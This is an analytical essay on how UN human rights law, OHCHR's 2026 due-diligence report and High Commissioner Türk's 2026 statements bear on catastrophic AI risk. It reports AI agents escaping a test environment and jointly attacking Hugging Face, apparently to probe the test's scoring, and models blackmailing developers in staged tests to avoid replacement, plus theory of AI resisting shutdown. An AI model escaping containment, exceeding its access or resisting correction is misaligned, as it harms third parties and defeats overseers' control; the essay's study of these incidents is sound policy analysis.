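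A buyer can still do something about catastrophic risk, although the experts did not examine this. A hospital that wants a program to summarise patients' notes cannot test whether the underlying model could help design a virus, but a national government that spends hundreds of millions on AI could refuse to buy from any developer that had not done such tests. The government would be using its influence as a customer, which is the kind of influence the Guiding Principles refer to.

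OHCHR's report explored how states and the companies that design, develop and implement AI can apply the Guiding Principles, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. That scope is wide enough to include a frontier developer. But both reports applied the Guiding Principles, so neither created binding duties for companies.

The Working Group wrote that effective redress needs strong institutions and a deep understanding of how technology interacts with existing abuses, and that both are missing. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a specialist in public procurement law, goes further and argues that states should explore preventative approaches, given the risk of mass harms. His argument is even stronger for a pandemic, because the dead could not receive redress.

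### Due diligence as a duty of states

The report that the Council commissioned in resolution 59/11, A/HRC/62/33, came out on 18 June 2026. In it, OHCHR treats due diligence as a legal obligation of states that long predates AI. This is a significant change, because a government that fails to investigate the dangers of AI may then be breaking international law, whatever its companies do.

According to *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, an article by García Salamanca published by the University of Valladolid, OHCHR bases the duty on cases about harm to other countries. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible because it had not warned British warships of mines in its waters.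 The smelter is the closer parallel for AI, since a private company did the damage and the victims lived abroad. A model that a company releases in one country could similarly help someone start an epidemic in another.

The more recent basis is a May 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The Court described "enhanced" due diligence, which García Salamanca summarises as comprehensive, forward-looking assessment using the best available science, along with independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedies. OHCHR applies this demanding standard to AI, but the opinion is weak authority for the two countries with most of the leading developers. China is outside the Court's region, and the United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Court interprets. A government wanting to avoid the duty would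 also argue that an opinion about the climate does not settle what states owe people regarding software.

States must act on harm that they know about or ought to know about. García Salamanca reports that OHCHR counts risks already documented in the scientific literature among these, so governments cannot claim to be surprised by them. OHCHR's examples are biased algorithms, discriminatory results and errors from automation. The same reasoning would seem to cover loss of control, now that the UN's Scientific Panel has reported that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Still, scientists can document a hazard without being able to say how probable a disaster is, so foreseeability requires a state to start looking into the hazard but does not supply the probability that the severity test lacks.

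García Salamanca identifies four functions of due diligence in the report: preventing harm, regulating business, providing accountability and remedies, and securing participation and international cooperation. OHCHR recommends a "smart mix" of binding and voluntary rules for business. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, an article from a civil society project on digital policy, adds that OHCHR wants regulators in higher-risk settings to have powers to investigate and enforce, including by requiring independent audits. As CADE describes them, the checks would look for discriminatory outcomes, errors, privacy violations and other effects on rights, although an audit of a frontier model could easily include tests for dangerous biological knowledge.

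The report has no enforcement mechanism. García Salamanca criticises OHCHR for not exploring what would happen to states that lack the will or the technical ability to assess the risks, and for closing by recommending that states use its advisory services. The criticism is fair, though OHCHR has no power to create an enforcement mechanism, and the Council had asked it only to clarify the law. Lack of technical ability may be the more serious obstacle, because very few governments could examine a frontier model themselves, even if the developer handed it over.

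### Precaution and the decision to stop

OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) examined AI in four sectors and proposed safeguards for states and businesses. Global Partners Digital recalls that OHCHR recommended halting or banning AI systems incompatible with human rights law, and regrets that resolution 53/29 contained only a weaker version of this recommendation. Such a ban applies when someone can show that a system violates the law.

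The 2026 report goes further because OHCHR invokes the precautionary principle, under which a government may have to act against a serious danger before scientists have established how big it is. If a state cannot adequately assess or mitigate the risks of AI in a sensitive area, due diligence may require it not to deploy the system. In García Salamanca's view, this effectively makes states show that a deployment is safe, instead of leaving affected people to prove that it harmed them.

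This part of OHCHR's work comes closest to solving the problem of unknown probabilities. The severity test gave the company no way to choose between the two experts whose estimates of the pandemic differed by a factor of a thousand. Under a precautionary rule, however, their disagreement would itself be a reason to hold the model back until better tests were available.

OHCHR names law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare administration and military applications as the areas where precaution may require stronger limits. These are all uses of AI, mostly by governments. The list does not include general-purpose models that companies offer to the public, or the training of more powerful ones. "Military applications" more naturally refers to armies than to a company whose customers include a terrorist, though it could be read to cover a model able to help make weapons.

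The report does cover model development in other ways. According to CADE, OHCHR applies states' duties to the design, development, purchase, sale and operation of AI, and says that governments must regulate developers. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, which covers an advance version of the report, says that due diligence should extend from design and training data to monitoring and remedies. García Salamanca mentions hardware manufacturers and cloud providers as parts of the supply chain, so OHCHR's scope was wider than BSR's. Developers therefore face assessment and regulation, while the instruction to refrain or prohibit concerns deployment. This is adequate for a welfare program, which does nothing to claimants until an agency deploys it, but less adequate for a frontier model, because criminals could steal it from the developer or it could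 escape control during testing, before anyone has deployed it.

A government could extend precaution to frontier models by analogy, and the rule would be strict under García Salamanca's reading of the burden of proof. Nobody can fully assess a general-purpose model, so a government that applied the principle literally would block tools that might help scientists develop vaccines. The rule would need to specify how much uncertainty is too much, and for which dangers, which OHCHR does not do even for the uses it names.

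### What OHCHR means by "systemic"

OHCHR uses "systemic" mainly in the human rights officials' sense. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists OHCHR's examples of group-based, systemic and cumulative harms. They include structural discrimination, mass surveillance that discourages people from exercising their rights together, closer monitoring of workers, and automated decisions in public administration that make errors progressively harder to detect. CADE lists similar examples under risks that are "systemic, large-scale and difficult to detect". Neither account's examples include a power grid collapse or a bank run.

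These harms can still be very large. García Salamanca cites OHCHR's warning that a small error rate can quickly affect a whole population. If a welfare program with 5 million claimants wrongly stops payments to 1 per cent of them, 50,000 people lose their income, perhaps overnight. But this is the same mistake repeated 50,000 times, whereas in a cascade one failure causes a different one.

OHCHR comes closer to the engineers' sense when it discusses AI agents. It wants due diligence to capture the indirect and cumulative effects of several agents, and García Salamanca says it is concerned with how they interact. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent misreads a price change as a sign of shortage and orders three times the usual amount of a medicine. Agents at other hospitals detect the falling stock and do the same, causing a real shortage within hours. Testing each agent separately might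 reveal nothing wrong, but an assessment of their interactions could find the problem. This part of the report could therefore be useful for assessing cascading failures, even though most of its examples concern discrimination and surveillance.

### Harm that accumulates

Human rights officials and people who worry about extinction often seem to be discussing different subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a way to connect them. She calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, destroys or permanently cripples humanity. In "accumulative" risk, smaller harms from AI build up and reinforce each other. Manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption, insecurity, loss of trust and violations of rights gradually weaken a society, until a shock it could once have survived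 causes an irreversible collapse.

OHCHR's report also includes several of those harms, and Kasirzadeh counts rights violations among the causes. If she is right, an official who investigates mass surveillance may be reducing existential risk without thinking of it that way. That would weaken Access Now's complaint that concern about existential risk draws attention away from real harms, because in accumulative cases both concerns would be about the same harms.

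The overlap is only partial. OHCHR asks states to identify cumulative harm, meaning how much people have suffered in total, especially in historically marginalised communities. Kasirzadeh asks whether a society can still recover. If every ministry in a country replaced its clerks with AI and the systems worked well for ten years, a count of cumulative harm would be low because few people would have suffered. But nobody would be left who could pay pensions or issue medicines by hand, so a failure that would once have caused a week of disruption could bring down the state.

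States could add this to the assessments OHCHR recommends by requiring each ministry to report whether it could still run its services without AI. They would have trouble combining the answers into one measure, because nobody has a unit for the loss of trust or of skilled clerks. In climate policy, from which OHCHR took its enhanced standard, governments can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide and compare the total with a temperature target. Without a similar unit, it would be easy to call almost any violation of rights a step towards collapse, and the word "existential" would not help a government decide which violation to deal with first.

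Adding up risks would also help with sudden disasters, which Kasirzadeh's accumulative account is not meant to explain. Suppose 20 developers each run the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance from the pandemic example, and the chances are independent. The probability that at least one of their models contributes to a pandemic within ten years is then about 2 per cent, although each developer's own assessment would show only 1 in 10,000 a year. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a terrorist who fails with one model can try the next. For the same reason, one careful developer might reduce the total danger very little. Governments can regulate all 20 developers, if necessary by agreement with each other, which is a good argument for making due diligence a duty of states as well as a responsibility of companies.

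## Existential risk: the High Commissioner's statements of 2026

In September 2026, High Commissioner Volker Türk asked governments to work together to regulate frontier AI companies because he feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. A year earlier, he had mostly warned about privacy, jobs and discrimination.

### What Türk said before September 2026

In July 2025, Türk spoke in Geneva at an event marking the twentieth anniversary of the World Summit on the Information Society. UN News (2025) reported his warnings about privacy, discrimination, free expression and a shared sense of truth. In the text of the speech on ReliefWeb, he also warned about the job market. He called for "more human rights, not less" in response to rapid change.

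He made his Frankenstein comparison that November, adding that present threats could "unleash unpredictable consequences", according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily. The threats he listed were already in B-Tech's taxonomy, although the comparison evokes a creation that escapes its maker. The practical help he offered was modest. UN News reported that OHCHR would open a helpdesk to advise governments, companies and campaigners on business and human rights.

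In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, an interviewer asked the High Commissioner for the biggest human rights risks of rapid AI expansion. He named inequity first, then bias and discrimination (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). He wanted companies to carry out human rights impact assessments (studies of how a product might affect people's rights) when they design, launch and market AI tools. His model was the pharmaceutical industry, where companies have to test a product for risks before they sell it, which can take a long time.

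The comparison implies a stronger rule than the one he proposed, because a drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine, while a company that assesses its own product can sell it whatever the results. Medicines are also an imperfect model for AI, since an AI agent with internet access can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, whereas a medicine stored in a laboratory does not affect the public.

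Türk did say in the interview that developers with a superficial knowledge of fundamental principles might create something they no longer control. But his example was Myanmar, where people had used social media to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. The companies involved failed terribly, but they could have switched their software off.

On 7 July 2026, at a UN summit on beneficial uses of AI, Türk again compared AI with medicines. His main worries were still mass surveillance, disinformation, bias and harm to children, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Komiseri Türk, yapay zekanın insanlara hizmet etmesini sağlamayı görev edindiklerini söyledi*. His emphasis seems to have shifted over the next two months, although this may reflect different audiences.

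### The attack on Hugging Face

Less than a week after that summit, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks in an environment meant to isolate them. They escaped and carried out the attack without human direction.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, also published reports. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack.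 They seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked.

Hugging Face was the victim, and none of these accounts describes physical injury. OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Fifteen US state attorneys general demanded that evidence be kept, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of test environments, and The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reported that Meta's had done something similar.

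The agents clearly acted outside human direction, which is the first part of loss of control. It is less clear whether the second part applies, that people cannot readily stop or correct the system. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them, but for several days it did not know it had any agents to contain.

Others drew conclusions from the incident before Türk did. On 30 July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to President Trump that called the attack a clear "warning shot". On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) argued, without relying on human rights law, that essential systems are at risk if researchers cannot reliably keep models from going rogue.

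### The speech to the Council on 7 September

Türk won a second four-year term in July 2026, despite opposition from Russia and the United States. This speech, which lasted about half an hour, was his first to the Council since then. The transcript, Türk's *HRC 63* (2026), begins with wars and has a short passage on AI between conflict and the climate.

Türk said that people inside the industry feared advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", and that he shared their concern. This was a big step for a human rights official, but he worded it carefully. "Could" leaves the probability open, and he presented the concern as one that other people already held. He did not explain how today's systems might lead to extinction. According to GDN Online, a spokesperson for his office later said that failures of powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions.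 She pointed to the Hugging Face attack as a sign that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. She was describing a possible catastrophe, but one well short of human extinction.

Türk was much more exact about other dangers in the same speech. Third World Network reported that he put deaths from the summer's European heatwaves at an estimated 35,000 and cited a figure of $6.7 trillion a year for the hidden costs of fossil fuels. Scientists can't count deaths from an event that has never happened, as they can with heatwaves, but Türk did not indicate even roughly how likely he thought the existential risk was.

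He then said that an AI system is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. This is the closest thing to a threshold in the speech, but it conflates what a system is able to do with whether it acts against its developers' wishes. A fairly weak model could escape a badly built test environment, and a far stronger one might stay inside because the environment was well built or because it could tell that its developers were watching.

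If escaping a test makes a system too powerful, OpenAI's agents had crossed Türk's threshold two months before he announced it. He did not say whether a company in that position should withdraw the model, stop training its successor or just build a better test environment.

A rule that penalised escapes could also discourage companies from looking for them. If one developer tests its agents thoroughly, finds an escape and reports it, while another hardly tests at all, the rule would penalise the careful developer. Regulators would need to require the same tests of every developer and have an independent party check the results. Türk asked for independent verification, which The Next Web described as the part the industry had most consistently resisted.

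His call for "cast iron guarantees" is harder to accept literally. The UN's Scientific Panel had reported in July that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. If governments insisted on one, they would have to stop developing such agents. Türk did not ask for that, so he was presumably using the phrase for emphasis. He could more usefully have said how much evidence of safety would be enough.

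Türk also complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI. The Next Web reported that he had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but he names no company in the transcript's passage on AI. He said he would write to AI companies within days.

Earlier in the speech, in the part about war, Türk joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. He said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August. This was the clearest prohibition in the speech, because a government could tell fairly easily whether it was complying.

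### Red lines

For civilian AI, Türk asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to unite around "agreed red lines" as a minimum. A red line is a prohibition that holds regardless of the benefits of crossing it. Including the supply chain was sensible, since the countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them have some influence over American and Chinese developers. But Türk did not list the red lines he wanted.

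More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, had already signed a more detailed proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the General Assembly in September 2025. It called for governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and to have an independent body enforce them. When Türk spoke, about four months before that deadline, The Next Web noted that no such agreement existed.

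CoinGeek lists some of the organisers' examples of limits. AI should not kill a human without meaningful human control and accountability. Nobody should use it for mass surveillance or for social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. Nobody should release, without control, cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The last of these comes close to describing the July incident, but the incident might not have breached it. OpenAI did not release the agents on purpose, and Hugging Face, which they attacked, is not a power grid. A company's lawyers could use both facts in its defence. A treaty would have to specify whether an accidental escape counts as a release, and whether a breach depends on what the agents attacked or on what they were capable of attacking.

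The organisers argued that red lines were feasible because AI companies had already written some into their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks are decent evidence that engineers can write down a threshold and test for it, but weaker evidence that a company will respect the threshold when a competitor is about to overtake it, because the company can rewrite its own framework.

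The European Union's AI Act has set binding red lines since February 2025, banning social scoring and some other practices, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. As The Next Web pointed out, these bans concern how people use AI, while Türk's remark about systems that are too powerful concerns what a system can do. A regulator can enforce a ban on social scoring by looking at a city's records, but it needs access to a model before anybody uses it to enforce a limit on capability.

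### The letter of 14 September

Türk wrote to countries and AI developers a week after the speech. His statement, "To protect human rights now and into the future, we must govern AI urgently", contains much more argument than the speech. The Tribune published the fullest account.

He began with harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, and the automation of essential services in ways that leave marginalised people behind. He then turned to AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. He wrote that recent events had shown advanced systems getting around safeguards, using deception and pursuing goals in ways their developers had not expected. If such agents fail, they could halt essential services and destabilise infrastructure. The Greek news site Newsbeast adds that whole populations could lose drinking water, heating and banking, and that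 AI is weakening the safeguards against developing weapons of mass destruction.

From this, Türk concluded that "all human rights are at risk", and he named life, food, privacy, health and security. Any disaster that killed everyone would put all rights at risk, so the phrase gives a government little help in deciding what to prevent. The link between a water system and the right to life is more useful, because it gives the ministry that runs the pumps a reason to ask what an AI agent could do to them.

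Türk also used "existential" more loosely in the letter than in the speech. In the speech he had referred to a risk to humanity. In the letter he warned of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. Work or schooling can suffer enormous damage while humanity survives, so a reader of the letter alone might take "existential" to mean "very serious".

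Türk said AI safety should protect future generations, among others. This fits existential risk well, because most of the people who would lose by extinction have not been born. But his closing argument was about young people now entering adulthood, who will inherit the results of decisions they had no say in. They are alive and already have rights, so the legal case for protecting them is much easier to make.

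### A wider meaning for "AI safety"

Türk wrote that AI safety must mean more than the reliability of a technical product and should include actively protecting people, communities and institutions. The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other senior figures, similarly declared that AI safety "must be broadened" to include social, political and economic effects. The declaration's signatories include Mary Robinson, a former High Commissioner, and Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel.

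Equating safety with reliability would miss some dangers, which is a good reason to widen the term. Software that identifies protesters from their faces may be perfectly reliable, but if a government uses it to jail them, it is more dangerous the better it works.

The wider meaning of "safety" also has a drawback. If it covers discrimination, jobs, democracy and escape from a test environment, a company can truthfully report a large safety budget without spending any of it on containing its agents. The legislators and Americans for Responsible Innovation used the word in its narrow sense, and their meaning was clear. Türk's specific demands reduce the problem because several of them deal with technical controls.

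### What Türk asked companies and governments to do

The High Commissioner asked companies to strengthen their controls, including automated monitoring of how models behave, and to tell each other which safeguards work and what they learned from incidents. He also wanted their due diligence to include shared safety standards. This would improve on the Guiding Principles, under which each company ranks its own risks.

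Türk's most unusual request was that companies immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement, as a precaution, until researchers have made it safe. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which can then do more of the work in the next round. Unlike most UN texts on AI, this request applies to development as well as the finished product.

People inside the industry had raised a similar concern in July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) describes an open letter signed by 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that recursive self-improvement was central to their worries. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.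 The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised this as a way to get more signatures and noted that the letter avoided spelling out the existential threats. Türk went further than the signatories by calling the risk existential and asking companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once.

His request would still be hard to apply. Programmers at AI companies use AI to write code every day, and some of that code goes into the next model. Companies would have to change almost everything they do if all of this counted as recursive self-improvement, but they could carry on much as before if the term covered only a system that designs its successor without human help. Türk also did not say who would decide that the research was complete.

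His demands on governments were more precise:

- Independent and technically competent experts should verify what AI agents can do, with access to the models, documents and test environments.
- Companies should have to report serious incidents in testing as well as in use.
- An independent body should have the power to investigate such incidents immediately, with full access.
- Human rights due diligence should be compulsory and continuous.
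- AI systems should have no legal personality, so that identifiable humans remain responsible for what an agent does.

These measures would have made a difference in July. OpenAI investigated its own agents, and METR is a private organisation with no legal power to demand a company's records. Under Türk's rules, OpenAI would have had to report the escape, and a public investigator could have started work without an invitation. The rule on legal personality would have stopped OpenAI from holding the agents responsible, though it did not try to. These measures might not have prevented the attack, since investigators arrive after something has gone wrong. Verification before the test might have helped more.

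### Which examples match real events

Some of the dangers that Türk described in September had already happened, and others were forecasts.

| Türk's example | What had happened |
|---|---|
| AI escapes its testing environment | OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, and other companies reported similar incidents |
| AI blackmails developers to avoid being turned off | Models had done this in staged tests |
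| AI gets around safeguards and deceives people | The Scientific Panel reported that models had broken safety instructions in laboratories and produced misleading test results |
| AI failures cut off water, heating and banking for whole populations | A forecast, with no event behind it |
| AI weakens safeguards against weapons of mass destruction | A claim about capability, with no attack behind it |

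Türk put the blackmail beside the escape as if both were the same sort of event, but only the escape harmed a real organisation. According to The Next Web, more than one company had published evaluations in which this kind of blackmail appeared. In the best-known case, which Anthropic described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, testers gave the model a role at an invented company, and it often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The engineer was also invented, and the testers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options.

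### Türk's speeches in the autumn

Türk returned to the subject at an AI summit in October. He said that the technology was raising worries about people's security, their ability to decide for themselves and their "survival as a species", as TV Santiago's *ONU alerta sobre riesgos de la IA* (2026) reported in Spanish. He distinguished accidental failures from deliberate misuse, and said that AI tools were already doing things their creators could not fully foresee or manage. In the same speech, he talked about students who remember less of what they learn. Both may be real problems, but raising them together makes it harder to tell which he would deal with first.

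On 15 October the High Commissioner told the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, that states and companies must build a working system of AI governance before it is too late, according to Radio Santa Cruz's *Alto Comisionado de ONU advierte sobre desafíos globales*. He gave an interview in Iceland the same month, which Vísir published under a headline about not knowing what monster is in the making.

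At the RightsX summit in Geneva on 19 November, the High Commissioner said that five companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with virtually no checks on them, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*. He said AI might soon be able to cut off the infrastructure of whole countries, "either on its own or in the wrong hands". He also said that people discussing the chances of civilisational collapse should ask "who decides what chances we take?"

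That question does not depend on knowing the probability. If one expert thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a collapse and another thinks it is 0.1 per cent, they will disagree about how much to spend on prevention, but both can object if a few executives accept the risk for 8 billion people without their consent. Governments also expose people to risks they have not individually accepted, such as those from nuclear power stations, but there are usually laws and a regulator to control those risks, and people can usually complain to a court. Türk made the point by saying that a bottle of milk has to pass more tests before it reaches a shop than an AI model does before its release.

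The argument concerns who should decide and leaves open what they should decide. An elected government could accept the risk after studying it and holding a public debate. Türk would have less reason to call that decision undemocratic, but it would be just as dangerous.

### What his office adds to the insiders' warning

Türk asserted that AI might be an existential risk, but he argued for a narrower claim. He reasoned roughly that AI agents now act with little supervision, that some have escaped their developers' control, and that water, food and health care increasingly depend on digital systems. An agent that got into those systems, by itself or on a criminal's behalf, could therefore deprive a great many people of what they need to live.

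Each of the first three steps has some support. The last is plausible, but breaking into a technology company is very different from shutting down a country's water supply, and Türk did not show how an agent would get from one to the other. Even a complete argument would establish a risk of catastrophe, not extinction, because most people would survive a long failure of water and electricity. To argue for a risk of extinction, he would have needed a further mechanism, such as an engineered pathogen or a system that resisted every attempt to stop it.

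Türk relied for that further step on industry insiders, who have access to models that outsiders cannot examine. One Anthropic employee said publicly that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Another, Jacob Coxon, resigned over similar fears, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He resigned the day after Türk's speech, so Türk can't have been relying on his resignation. These statements are good evidence that the fear is sincere but much weaker evidence for the number, which no experiment has measured.

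Türk's reliance on insiders also seems inconsistent with his distrust of the industry. In the speech he mocked the "unimaginable" computing capacity that "we are repeatedly told" AI has. Some critics suspect that executives exaggerate the dangers of AI to make their products sound impressive. Türk did not explain why he believed the companies about the danger while doubting their other claims. The UN's own Scientific Panel, which had warned of possible "catastrophic outcomes" two months earlier, would have been a better source. Türk welcomed the Panel's creation in the speech but did not use its findings.

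OHCHR has no laboratory for testing models, so it could contribute more on law than on evidence. Its June 2026 report had already set out states' duty of due diligence and the case for precaution, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes that the report was meant to clarify obligations that had received little attention. Türk's demands for verification and mandatory due diligence follow naturally from that report. But he cited no treaty article in the part of his September speech about AI, and he needed one to get from the claim that AI could end humanity to the claim that states are legally bound to prevent it. The obvious choice is the article of the Covenant that protects the right to life.

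### How others responded

No company, government or large human rights organisation seems to have published a direct reply to Türk's letter by December 2026. In November, he said only that he had written to the frontier companies.

The industry's closest thing to a response was an essay Amodei published on 12 September, before the letter. It called for outside evaluation of AI models, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Türk welcomed the proposal but called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient". The difference between voluntary and mandatory oversight matters most for verification, because a company can dismiss an evaluator it has invited.

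Companies also had a reason to resist strict limits on powerful models. In August, several had argued in an open letter that making AI widely available for cyber defence would help to fix weaknesses "accumulated for years". If so, keeping a strong model from the public could leave hospitals and water companies easier to attack. Türk does not account for this risk in his threshold for systems that are too powerful, although defenders could still use a model that had passed the verification he demands.

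Governments reacted to Amodei's proposal rather than Türk's. Trump and other Republicans opposed it. China's foreign ministry asked for cooperation, while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal a tactic for preserving American superiority, because Amodei had also favoured tighter export controls against China. That objection would apply less easily to Türk, who had asked the United States and China to align their rules and had not proposed restricting either country's access to technology.

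The High Commissioner had no more success with the US government. When he spoke in November, Trump was in Shenzhen, rejecting any global regulation of AI, according to Key4biz's *ONU* (2026). The Human Rights Council had adopted an AI resolution six weeks earlier, apparently without addressing the High Commissioner's warning.

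## The right to life as a duty to prevent AI catastrophe

In September, Türk could have cited Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives every human being a right to life, requires the law to protect that right, and forbids arbitrary killing. Most of the rest of the article deals with the death penalty. The text is from 1966, so any duty to regulate AI developers has to come from later interpretation.

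### What General Comment 36 asks of states

The fullest interpretation of the right to life is *General comment No. 36*, which the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in 2018. It says that states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private persons and entities. A state can violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. A government might therefore be in breach if it ignored good evidence that a developer's model could help to kill many people, before anyone had used the model.

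The duty covers only reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on the state. Whether a burden is disproportionate presumably depends on how many lives are at stake, but the Committee did not say this.

Four other passages cover particular dangers:

| Subject | What the Committee wrote | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| General conditions in society | States should address conditions that directly threaten life, and plan where necessary for disasters such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks | Backup power and water in case an AI agent attacks a grid |
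| Weapons of mass destruction | States must take all necessary measures to stop these weapons spreading, including to non-state groups | Controls on a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen |
| Autonomous weapons | States should not develop and operate them unless it is clear that their use complies with Article 6 | Civilian models, but only by analogy |
| Environmental harm | States should assess environmental impacts, consult other countries and pay due regard to the precautionary approach | Other dangers of unknown size, but only by analogy |

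The passage on weapons of mass destruction is probably the most useful for AI. The UN Human Rights Committee used "must" there, while the passages on general conditions and the environment mostly use "should". It also called for "all necessary measures" without repeating the limit about disproportionate burdens, although it tied the measures to states' existing international obligations. Among those obligations, Security Council resolution 1540 has since 2004 required all states to prohibit non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control related materials.

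Although an AI model is not a weapon, and the Committee was presumably thinking of things like uranium and nerve agents, a model could give a small group the knowledge it was missing to make a pathogen. A government that leaves such a model unregulated has not taken a measure that may well be necessary. A lawyer can make this argument without proving anything about human extinction.

In two less prominent passages, the Committee wrote that states should ensure strict independent testing of police weapons such as Tasers and rubber bullets, and that the law must set procedures for activities that may cause death, such as administering new drugs. Türk's comparison between AI and medicines therefore has some basis in the Committee's reading of Article 6, though he did not mention that reading.

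### The argument from precaution

The most developed attempt to apply this law to extinction is by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. The three are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI may threaten humanity's existence, and nobody knows how likely this is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm.
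3. This is a general principle of international law, so it covers AI as well as pollution.
4. The right to life includes a duty to prevent deaths, and precaution is part of that duty when a threat is grave but uncertain.
5. States must therefore regulate AI development, whether a government or a company carries it out.

Human rights law makes the argument more practical because several courts and committees already hear complaints about the right to life. Precaution, by contrast, is mostly a principle of environmental law, and it would be hard to find an international court with the power to apply it to AI. Human rights treaties do not bind companies, so under this argument the duty falls on states.

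### The evidence that AI is dangerous enough

Druzin and colleagues explain the danger with a theory that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular. A very capable AI system would have reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. If it were more intelligent than its operators, they might be unable to stop it. Druzin and colleagues distinguish the control problem (whether people can stop or correct a system) from the alignment problem (whether it does what they intended), and think the outcome would be catastrophic only if developers solved neither.

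The paper's scheme leaves out misuse. It counts a model that stays under control and does what its user wants as the best outcome, but such a model could help a terrorist cause a pandemic. The paper's evidence therefore supports a case about loss of control, while the clearest duty in General Comment 36 concerns weapons. The paper does not use the General Comment's passage on weapons of mass destruction.

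They also rely on surveys of researchers, but they conflate two of them. They report that over a third of the respondents to a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that "these respondents" put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. But those respondents, who were researchers working on language, were asked only whether a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible. The 10 per cent figure comes from a separate survey by the research group AI Impacts. Calling a catastrophe plausible is a much weaker claim than giving it a one in ten chance.

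The evidence is better now than when they wrote, because of the Scientific Panel's findings on control and the attack on Hugging Face. Neither shows that extinction is likely. But a government can no longer dismiss loss of control as hypothetical, as one industry group did in 2024 when it said California's proposed safety law responded to "speculative fiction".

### Whether precaution applies outside environmental law

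The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN environment conference in 1992. Druzin and colleagues show that states have since written precaution into treaties on chemicals and genetically modified organisms, and into world trade rules on food safety. They conclude that the principle covers dangerous technologies in general.

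Their own footnotes give good reasons for doubt. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. At least one specialist they cite, Arie Trouwborst, thinks it applies only to the environment. Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires states to act or only permits them to. Even if it only permits action, it could help a government that restricts a dangerous model defend itself against a complaint that it is blocking trade.

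In General Comment 36, the Committee asked states to "pay due regard to" the precautionary approach, but at the end of a list of environmental measures. Druzin and colleagues extend this to AI on the grounds that the right to life should be effective in practice. This is a reasonable way to read a human rights treaty, but it is their inference, and the Committee did not decide it.

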